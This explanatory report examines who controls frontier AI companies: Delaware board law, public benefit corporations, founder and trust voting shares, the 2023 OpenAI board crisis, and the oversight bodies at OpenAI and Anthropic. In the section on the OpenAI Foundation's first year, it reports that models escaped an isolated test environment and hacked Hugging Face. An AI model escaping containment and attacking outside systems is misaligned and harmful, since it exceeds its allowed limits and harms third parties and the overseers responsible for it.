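# How boards, founders and staff keep or lose influence over the AI systems their companies build

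## Who decides what an AI company trains, releases and sells

A few companies, known as frontier AI companies, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI and Anthropic are independent companies whose main business is AI. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI group are parts of much larger firms, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now belongs to the rocket maker SpaceX. The insiders at a frontier AI company are its directors, founders and staff, as opposed to its investors, customers and regulators.

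Controlling an AI system means deciding what to train, how much computing power to spend on it, and how the model should behave, including which requests it should refuse and whose instructions it should follow. It also means deciding when to release the model, which customers to sell it to, and who may copy or alter its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. American company law gives nearly all of these decisions to the board of directors. Boards delegate most of them to a chief executive, who depends on the people able to do the work.

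### What a board is and what it owes

Most of the relevant law is Delaware's because OpenAI and Anthropic, like most large American companies, are incorporated there. (SpaceX is an exception. According to the Oxford policy fellow Gill Whitehead in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future*, Musk moved it to Texas, which has a business court friendly to directors.) Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board manages the company's business or directs the people who manage it. Shareholders have no right to run the company day to day, as the online law textbook at Open Casebook explains. They do elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of shares can ordinarily vote to remove them, with or without a reason.

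Few directors work at the company full time. A board cannot pick training data or read every test result, so it sets the long-term strategy, hires a chief executive, and relies on what managers report. Its most drastic power is to fire that chief executive.

Directors owe the company loyalty and care. *The Delaware Way*, an official State of Delaware guide, explains both duties. Loyalty means acting in good faith for the company and its stockholders, never for oneself. It also bars directors from breaking the law for profit and requires them to keep some watch on whether managers comply with regulation. Care means basing decisions on the facts that matter and reading management's account of them critically.

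Courts enforce these duties lightly. Under the business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess a decision, even one that turned out badly, if most of the directors had no conflicting interest in it and they made it carefully and in good faith. A court will step in over carelessness only if it amounts to gross negligence, and even then a company's charter can free directors from paying damages. So a board that holds back a finished model, or approves a doubtful one, will seldom have to justify the choice to a judge. The pressure on directors comes instead from those who can replace them or whom the company cannot do without.

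### What a public benefit corporation changes

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. OpenAI turned its commercial operations into one in October 2025 (Chris Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). Delaware has allowed the form since 2013. The law firm Weil, in *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, counts nearly two dozen such companies that trade on public markets or plan to do so soon.

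Directors of an ordinary corporation may serve the interests of employees, customers or humanity at large only as a means of ultimately benefiting stockholders. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 365. Duties of directors* (2024), directors of a public benefit corporation balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's charter, as quoted in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), commits the company to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

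In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P*, a Delaware judge, Vice Chancellor Cook (2026), considered how much the balancing duty changes what directors must do when they sell control of a company. The case concerned MPower, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students. MPower was short of cash, and two of its lenders offered a rescue that would raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Holders of more than half the stock objected and asked for a vote, but a committee of three independent directors approved the deal without one. In an ordinary corporation, directors who sell control must try to get stockholders the best price reasonably available. Cook ruled in July 2026 that directors of a public benefit corporation have no such single-minded duty, and dismissed the stockholders' suit.

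The suit failed because of a safe harbour in the statute, under which a director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed and disinterested and some people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. The stockholders had complained only about the search for a better deal, which concerned just one of the three interests. The test is lenient enough that Anthropic's directors would be fairly secure from investors' lawsuits if they postponed a profitable model on safety grounds, and about as secure if they released it for the revenue after honestly considering the risks.

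The arrangement gives people outside the company very little, since under the Delaware Code directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the company's own legal form lets directors balance public interests but makes them answerable only to stockholders. OpenAI has a stricter rule for decisions about safety and security. Its restructuring agreements require it to consider only its mission when making them, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026).

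### What a special voting share does

If directors answer to whoever elects them, the way to steer a board over many years is to control the election. The Delaware Code makes this easy by letting a charter give any class of stock, even a class of one share, the right to elect one or more directors. Only holders of that class can then vote those directors out without cause. A special voting share carries defined voting rights, such as electing directors, out of proportion to any ownership stake.

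At Anthropic, one special share gives the founders 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters and another lets a trust choose most of the board, according to *Anthropic IPO* in Financial Express. Someone who bought every share offered to the public would still lose a contested vote to the founders. The company warns in its share prospectus that this structure could lead to decisions against investors' financial interests, in a passage quoted in The Straits Times article *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

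Even when someone holds a special voting share, the directors and the chief executive run the company between elections. The holder influences their decisions mostly because they know the holder can replace them.

### The decisions one by one

Deciding what to train and deciding how much computing power to use are nearly one decision, because the budget limits the size of the model. The board approves the strategy, but the chief executive and a few senior scientists decide what it contains. At Anthropic, co-founder Jared Kaplan guides the long-term research agenda and oversees the development of its main models, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). Researchers can stall a project by declining to work on it, but they cannot start a large one alone, because training a single model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or even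 billions, and the company's leaders control that money. A venture capitalist conceded this in Brookings' *Researchers United*, an essay from early 2025 that otherwise makes a strong case for staff power.

Computing suppliers, some of which are also investors, can delay an AI company's plans too. In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which had already committed to buying $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, the Bulgarian outlet Investor.bg reported in *Anthropic планира листване още през 2026 г*. Such stakes may carry few votes. The Straits Times mentions a class of Anthropic stock that gives strategic partners only minimal voting rights. A cloud company could deliver capacity late without any votes, but this would also delay its own revenue, so the threat is probably weaker than it looks from the sums involved.

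Formal authority over a model's behaviour again belongs to the company's leadership, which usually sets out its intentions in a public document, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. But researchers make many small choices about data, grading and testing in turning that document into a finished model. These choices may give ordinary staff their greatest influence with the least fuss, though that influence may shrink. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for, among other things, training that departs from the constitution.

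Companies have written most about release decisions. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's dangers and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and may accept any remaining risk. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the group cannot stall a launch, because leadership can decide without it. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The board can reverse leadership's decision. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, Stokel-Walker reports, a safety committee within the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The foundation also appoints and removes the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company.

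Anthropic's chief executive shares the decision with a Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff who carries out its safety policy. Under that policy, the two make the "ultimate determination" and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent trust that elects and removes a majority of Anthropic's directors. The board and the trust must both give explicit approval in one case, when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the claim that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the dangers other developers' models already pose. The policy is voluntary, and the board can amend it after consulting the trust. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit mandate for such questions to go to the board.

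Staff who test models and build safeguards can slow a release by reporting that the work is unfinished or that a safeguard fails. Leaders can overrule them but risk some embarrassment, because other employees may find out. Anthropic promises to show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, and OpenAI's staff can ask for a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendation. A company can also break up the teams that do this work. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and spread its duties among other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

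The chief executive also decides on sales, with the board involved in the largest deals. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the safety policy. Deciding whom to sell to often means deciding how much capability to sell them. OpenAI, for example, lists vetting customers and reserving higher capabilities for trusted ones among its possible safeguards. Employees have also fought over sales decisions, and Brookings cites their resistance to military contracts as a sign of their power.

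The company owns the weights, and its leadership sets the rules for access to them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, lists encryption, detailed logging, multi-party approval and monitoring of staff for unusual activity among the protections for unreleased weights. If several people have to approve a request, any of them can refuse it. This is about the closest an engineer comes to having a formal veto, and the engineer can lose it if someone changes the list of approvers.

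### Exit, voice and leverage

An engineer who thinks a release is unsafe usually has no authority to stop it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described how people respond when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. They can leave (exit), or they can object and try to change things from within (voice). A credible threat to leave strengthens an objection, because managers know they may lose the person if they ignore it. But Hirschman also saw that when leaving is easy, the people who care most tend to go early, and the organisation loses its best critics. When Dario Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI over disagreements about safety and founded Anthropic, they gave up their say in what OpenAI did.

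Leverage is the ability to change a company's decision because it would lose something by refusing you. You have leverage when the company needs something from you, you can credibly withhold it, and the company cannot replace you in time. Timing matters because a company that could hire an equally good researcher within a year may still give way if the model is due next month.

The argument for staff leverage is that their skills are scarce. The Brookings essay repeats one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, though the number had since grown. It puts the pay of standout researchers at $5 million a year or more. The guess is second-hand and the author invests in AI, but salaries like that are hard to explain unless companies badly need these researchers. Even so, the author doubts that any single employee could stop a release,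 and observes that when people resign, others take their place, often with similar ideas. A company can usually replace one person but may not be able to replace its whole staff. When OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, employees revolted and he was back within four days.

The public did not elect these directors, founders or engineers and cannot vote them out, so it may not have reason to welcome their influence. Whitehead, writing in May 2026 about the concentration of control in founders, objects to treating individual judgment as the final line of defence, and the same objection applies to staff. The essay for Brookings describes staff more favourably, as people with less ego at stake than their bosses and less reason to maximise the value of the company's stock. That is surely true of some, but a researcher on $5 million a year has a large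 personal interest in the company's success, and employees can use their leverage to hurry a release as well as to delay one.

Access that lets a conscientious employee interfere with a dangerous project also lets a malicious one steal or alter a model. Anthropic recommends that, once AI systems can do the work of large research teams, the whole industry adopt controls strong enough to restrain its most privileged technical staff and even chief executives.

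## The board's power to dismiss a chief executive, and why it failed at OpenAI in 2023

A simple majority of directors can ordinarily dismiss a chief executive at any time and for any reason, though an employment contract may entitle that person to severance pay. Doing so without warning is harder, because chief executives usually sit on the board and get notice of its meetings, and in most Delaware companies directors can act without a meeting only if all of them sign the decision. On paper, OpenAI's board was one of the least constrained in America. Its bylaws let a majority of directors remove a colleague from the board in writing, without a meeting or any warning. The board belonged to the nonprofit that then controlled the whole business, and since a nonprofit has no shareholders, no investor could vote the directors out afterwards.

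A company still has to function the day after its board dismisses the chief executive. The board needs a successor who will take the job and defend the decision to colleagues, and a public explanation specific enough to persuade people who liked the former chief executive. Most of the senior staff have to stay. The company needs cash to pay them and, if it trains AI models, a supplier willing to keep providing computers. Directors would ideally arrange all this in advance, but anyone they consult might warn the chief executive, who could then rally allies. OpenAI's directors chose secrecy and, apart from naming a successor, prepared very little.

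### How four directors came to agree

OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Three worked at the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent directors who held no shares in the company: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

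Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. In sworn testimony (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, 2025), he said this had not been feasible until several other directors left and the majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". When he told the independent directors of his concerns, they asked for evidence, and he wrote them a 52-page memo. It began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

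On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive, according to Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. They held four of the board's six votes, and Altman and Brockman, who held the other two, were excluded.

### From 17 to 22 November

Altman learned of the decision on a video call on Friday 17 November, minutes before it took effect. OpenAI (2023) announced that a review by the board had found him "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work. The company gave no example of what he had concealed. It also announced that Brockman would lose his position as chair but stay at the company, and it predicted a "seamless transition".

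Brockman quit within hours. The Information reported that three senior researchers resigned that night: Jakub Pachocki, the director of research; Aleksander Madry, who led a team evaluating potential risks from AI; and Szymon Sidor, who had been there for seven years. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had received almost no notice. The dismissal also threatened a deal in which employees were about to sell some of their shares.

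Over the weekend OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. This is a defensible reading of a charity's duties, because OpenAI existed to make sure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and one can imagine cases in which closing the company would serve that purpose. But it was a terrible thing to tell people whose jobs and savings depended on the company, and the staff soon repeated the remark in their letter to the board.

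Sutskever also described a call that weekend about merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of the combined company. He did not know which side had contacted the other first. He opposed the idea and remembered the other directors as much more open to it. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

On Sunday 19 November Altman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate his return. He and Murati exchanged 78 text messages between that evening and the next morning, according to trial exhibits described by Field. Murati told him that the directors did not care if everyone quit. By then she had effectively stopped acting as the board's chief executive. The directors replaced her that night with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

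Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at the company, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire every OpenAI employee. On Monday 20 November, staff sent the board a letter threatening to take up the offer unless all the directors resigned and Altman and Brockman returned. They wrote that they could not work for people who lacked "competence, judgment and care", and that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

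Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* reports that about 500 people had signed the letter at first, and more than 700 by the afternoon. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) puts the count at 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, by the end of the day. Other reports differ by a few names, and the Associated Press could not independently confirm that every signature came from an employee, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal, which left three directors holding out.

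The board agreed late on Tuesday 21 November to reinstate Altman. He and Brockman gave up their board seats for the time being, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. By Wednesday 22 November OpenAI had a new board of three: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair; the economist Larry Summers; and D'Angelo. Of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, only D'Angelo kept a seat. Altman formally resumed the post a week later. In messages to staff that OpenAI published, he wrote that the company had lost no employees or customers, and Taylor announced that Microsoft would get a non-voting observer on the board.

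### What came out later

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people, reviewed more than 30,000 documents and finished in March 2024. In the summary that OpenAI released, they blamed a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board. They found that the directors had described their reasons accurately in their public statement and had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. They also found that the directors had acted hastily, without warning any of the key people, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

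WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The second finding clears Altman of less than it appears to, because a board may dismiss a chief executive for conduct that falls well short of requiring dismissal, and loss of trust is a common reason. Taylor told reporters that the review also found that the directors had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024).

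Nobody outside OpenAI can check these conclusions against the evidence, because the company published only the summary. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board under the deal that restored Altman, so they had some reason to want the matter closed. Sutskever, who had less reason to defend them, testified that he knew of no grounds to doubt their independence.

Much more emerged from OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused the company and Altman of betraying its nonprofit mission. Toner testified that the directors had acted on a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to their oversight, rather than on any single event, Fortune (2026) reported. As one example, she said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal. Field also describes allegations about Altman's ownership of OpenAI's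 startup fund and what he told directors about the company's safety processes.

The last of these seems to conflict with WilmerHale's finding about safety, but the two can be reconciled. No dangerous product prompted the vote. But directors rely on managers' reports to judge whether a product is safe, and they can't do that once they stop believing what the chief executive tells them.

Murati's recorded testimony supported part of the directors' case. She described Altman as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She insisted that her concerns were entirely about management. Altman called himself honest, spoke of "misunderstandings" and denied trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

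The testimony also showed how little the directors had checked. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Sutskever conceded that he had relied on Murati for several of the memo's accusations and had not thought to speak to the other people it named. The memo also discussed whether a model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed to go through a safety review board, and he admitted that he had not really known Altman's position on this. He called the whole process rushed and attributed this to the board's inexperience. Sutskever did not withdraw the accusations, and his testimony does not show that they were false. But with so little checked, the directors would have struggled to publish a detailed case that weekend, even if they had wanted to.

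The trial ended on 18 May 2026 without settling whether Altman had misled the directors or whether they had treated him fairly. After two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury decided that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted that verdict and dismissed the claims, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman*. She so did not need to rule on either question. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* described the allegations about Altman's conduct as largely unresolved.

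### Why the board lost

People have offered four explanations for why the dismissal failed: the directors handled it badly, the staff were protecting their money, the staff were loyal to Altman, or OpenAI depended too heavily on Microsoft. All four could be true, but each predicts something different about who would turn against the board and when.

The directors' poor handling of the dismissal seems to explain only part of the opposition to it. Some opponents had been left in the dark. Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about Altman's supposed lack of candour, and he called the directors' conduct "amateur city", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. The staff's letter also complained about the process by which the board had removed Altman and Brockman. But Murati and Sutskever signed that letter too, and they knew the case against Altman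 better than almost anyone. A fuller public explanation would probably have won over some of the staff, but not Murati and Sutskever.

The directors' worst mistake may have been about Murati. By Toner's account, which Field reports, Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. The directors had expected her to legitimize it herself by telling her colleagues that her own complaints had helped bring it about. She never did, and it seems that nobody had settled this before the announcement. Toner compared her to someone checking the weather before choosing a side, and said "she didn't realize that she was the wind". Sutskever misjudged the staff just as badly. He had expected them not to "feel strongly either way".

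The second explanation concerns the share sale. Investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital had agreed to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more, from employees and other holders, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the deal was back on track as soon as Altman was reinstated. If employees had sold all $1 billion of that stock, they would have received an average of about $1.3 million each. Thrive had bought in at a valuation of $29 billion earlier the same year, according to Fortune (2023), so the value of employees' shares had roughly tripled within months.

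Those sums would give anyone a reason to want Altman back. But if money had been the main motive, the people with the most shares to sell should have signed first, and recent hires should have been slower to sign. This is untested, because nobody has published a comparison of signatures with shareholdings. That 97% signed suggests that people with little to sell joined in too, although they still had shares to earn. Because walking out would have ruined the share sale, money better explains why staff would threaten to leave than why they would actually go.

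Sutskever doesn't fit this explanation well. He voted to dismiss Altman even though he owned a great deal of stock, which was worth about $5 billion by November 2025 according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He denied having worried about his equity that weekend. At the trial, he said he had changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed.

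Loyalty best explains the resignations on the first night. Brockman, Pachocki, Madry and Sidor resigned before Microsoft had offered anybody a job, and before there was a letter or any sign that Altman might return. Loyalty is a less convincing explanation for the 747 people who signed the letter. They included Altman's two most important internal critics, and some of the others may have signed out of fear. Toner has since said that many employees feared retaliation if they didn't support him. With a public campaign under way in a company of 770, it would have taken some courage to be among the last 23 who hadn't signed. The quick rise from about 500 signatures could reflect that pressure, but it could also reflect people in California waking up and reading their messages.

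The timing of the staff revolt fits the view that OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft was decisive. Individual researchers resigned on Friday, but the mass threat to leave came on Monday, after Microsoft's hiring announcement, and the signatories cited Microsoft's assurance of jobs in their letter. Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but it had no board seat or vote. Its influence came from being able to employ the whole staff together and give them the computers they needed to continue their work. Other companies would have hired some of them, and Murati told Nadella in a message that she worried about losing researchers to Google DeepMind or Musk. But staff scattered among competitors could not have rebuilt OpenAI elsewhere, so the threat would have been much weaker without Microsoft.

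Microsoft could not have reversed the dismissal alone, because its job offer would have been useless if OpenAI's employees had wanted to stay. The most likely explanation is that the directors had prepared poorly and had no senior insider to speak for them, and that Microsoft's offer then let the staff threaten to leave together at little risk to themselves. Money and loyalty both help explain why so many were willing to do so, but the evidence does not show how much each mattered. The board might have kept enough of the staff if it had secured a committed successor and prepared a checked case for the dismissal that it could publish, but it would still have needed Microsoft to stay neutral.

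### What it cost

Toner and McCauley lost their board seats and with them any say over OpenAI. Neither held shares in the company. Toner's career does not seem to have suffered. She became well known as a commentator on AI policy and is now the interim executive director of her research centre at Georgetown. Sutskever also lost his seat, left OpenAI in 2024 and founded a competitor, Safe Superintelligence. He kept his stake in OpenAI, which kept rising in value, and he testified that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Murati, who had helped to remove Altman and then to reinstate him, returned to her old post and left in September 2024 to start her own company.

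Altman was back on the board by March 2024. The three new directors who joined with him were Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. The board also adopted new governance guidelines, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and several new committees. The hotline at least addresses a failing of 2023, when the main evidence about the chief executive reached the directors through a colleague's private screenshots.

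It is hard to tell from outside whether the new board would be more willing to dismiss Altman. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that companies have to disclose too little for anyone to judge how well they are governed. The new directors had more experience of running large organisations, which pleased some business customers. One consultant told CIO Dive that "adults" had replaced an "odd group of academics and technologists". The outgoing directors had been appointed as independent directors with no shares in the company so that they could act against its commercial interest if the mission required it.

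OpenAI's business hardly suffered. By the time of the verdict in Musk's case, the company was valued at $852 billion, about ten times its valuation in the share sale that the crisis had threatened. Altman's reputation fared worse. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack his credibility on the witness stand. The jury heard in detail the accusations that the directors had summarized in 2023 as a failure to be "consistently candid".

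## Foundations and trusts that choose the directors

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but he returned because the staff and Microsoft took his side. Today the OpenAI Foundation, a charity, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can replace most or all of the directors at their respective companies. Both companies say this arrangement protects their public mission from the pressure to make money.

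Each body chooses directors but does not run the company. The directors hire the chief executive and can dismiss them, and the chief executive directs everyone else. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that Anthropic's trust has no direct power to dismiss the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The trust can only elect directors who might dismiss him.

To stop a chief executive from doing something dangerous, the trustees of such a body must first find out about it, and nearly everything they know comes from the company they are watching. They must then agree that it is serious, perhaps within days if a release is close. If the existing directors won't act, the trustees need replacements willing to join a board in the middle of a fight. The new directors must understand a technical dispute well enough to overrule the person who knows most about it, and if they dismiss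 that person, they need a successor whom the staff will follow. OpenAI's directors failed to find such a successor in 2023, and an extra body above the board would not have helped them find one.

The trustees also need the will to act. If they replace directors, people will think the company is in crisis, and staff and customers could leave, which would damage the mission the trustees are there to protect. Part-time trustees will be tempted to wait for better evidence, and by the time they have it the model may already be on sale.

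TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it couldn't. The trustees cannot remove a chief executive overnight, but Anthropic's directors can, like those of almost any company, and the trust chose most of them.

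### The OpenAI Foundation

Until October 2025 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and a cap limited how much profit investors could take. The restructuring removed the cap and turned the business into a public benefit corporation. Because charitable assets were at stake, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to block the restructuring. Delaware's attorney general issued a "statement of no objection", and California's, Rob Bonta, said his office would not oppose the plan in court, Fortune (2025) reported. In return OpenAI made 20 promises, by the count of the campaign group Not For Private Gain.

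The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and, separately, Class N stock, a special class of share that controls the board. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy (2026) and fellow campaigner Orson Aguilar warn investors that the Foundation could sell its whole 26% and still control the board. Anyone worried about the mission might welcome such a sale, because the stake gives the charity an enormous financial interest in the company it supervises. Not For Private Gain valued the stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026, so every 1% fall in OpenAI's valuation costs the Foundation about $2 billion that it could have given away.

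The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) describes the powers that Class N stock gives the Foundation besides choosing directors. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell the business or, with some exceptions, create other stock that votes on directors. Before the Foundation consents to a change of control, or to any serious weakening of its Class N rights, it must give the attorney general 21 days' notice. He can hire experts to study the plan at the Foundation's expense, and an incomplete notice does not count. The notice period gives the state time to go to court, but the state has no veto. The Foundation's board may also decide to give up the Class N stock.

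The Foundation can also intervene more directly through its Safety and Security Committee, which can order safeguards and halt a release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend every meeting of the company's board and must receive the information its directors get, but he cannot be a director himself. On paper, this access does much to help the committee learn of problems in time to act. The committee's authority over the company rests on a contract that gives it "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. OpenAI has not published that contract or explained how it defines "safety and security", according to Not For Private Gain, so outsiders cannot tell whether a military sale, for example, would need the committee's approval.

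Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. California's agreement gave OpenAI a year to appoint at least one director besides Kolter who would serve only on the Foundation's board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes a matching condition from Delaware. OpenAI met the requirement on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, by appointing Paul Christiano. He is an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. He and Kolter are now the only two of the Foundation's 11 directors who are not on the company's board.

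### The Foundation's first year

Campaigners have published two detailed reviews of how well OpenAI has kept its promises. One, *OpenAI Report Card*, concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent, and calls the second independent seat the "bare minimum". It also lists directors' business ties. Altman has personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI, and board chair Bret Taylor runs Sierra, a software company that partners with OpenAI.

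The other review, by Not For Private Gain, appeared shortly before Christiano's appointment and goes through the agreement promise by promise. It found the Foundation's formal powers intact but judged OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on putting the mission first in safety decisions, giving the Foundation enough resources, and having a majority of independent directors. Its evidence is strongest on resources. The Safety and Security Committee consists of part-time directors, and the group found no sign that anyone at the Foundation works full time on overseeing the company, although the Foundation has hired people to give away money. Two directors who joined both boards in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

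The committee's hardest challenge was a serious accident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026. The company's models had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Around 700 AI agents took part. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The company took a week to realise that its models were behind the attack.

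The committee's power to halt a release could not have prevented this damage, which came from models still being tested. Its authority also covers development, so it could have demanded tighter controls on the tests if someone had told it about the earlier warning signs. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had. OpenAI later gave the committee oversight of its investigation into the incident. Oversight after an accident is useful, but a committee with no staff of its own will usually learn of problems only when the company chooses to report them.

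The best answer to the critics comes from sworn testimony by OpenAI's directors in Elon Musk's lawsuit. Kolter said in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for a model's release to be delayed twice, and had caused other delays by requesting more data before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back. Taylor's testimony helped the company less. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and described the for-profit company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain takes this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders have half forgotten the Foundation's duty to supervise them. That may be too harsh, since he was asked about research, but it is an odd way for the chair of both boards to describe the body that can stop a release.

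Some of the critics' complaints are weaker than others. *OpenAI Report Card* accuses OpenAI of quietly dropping safety from its mission statement, but *Not For Private Gain* marks the company as compliant on keeping its mission unchanged. The agreement protects the mission as written in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, while the accusation seems to concern how OpenAI words its mission elsewhere.

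### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust, unlike OpenAI's Foundation, has no financial stake in the company. The details became public when Anthropic filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. Its shares began trading on 19 November. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the filing creates five classes of common stock and offers only one to the public.

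| Class | Who holds it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One vote per share, and a share in profits |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on limited matters only |
| F | The co-founders, through a jointly held company | 50.1% of the vote on general matters |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | A share in profits, with almost no votes |
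| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |

The letters can mislead. Class N stock is what controls OpenAI's board, while at Anthropic it is stock that hardly votes at all.

Anthropic's trust holds a single Class T share, which elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). When Anthropic set up the trust, the Class T stock gave it the right to elect a number of directors that would gradually increase, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance described in 2023.

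The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic and with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. In January 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined. The existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, so the company they supervise can influence who joins them but doesn't make the final decision. Neither investors nor the public can vote trustees out, and the lack of an investor vote protects them from commercial pressure.

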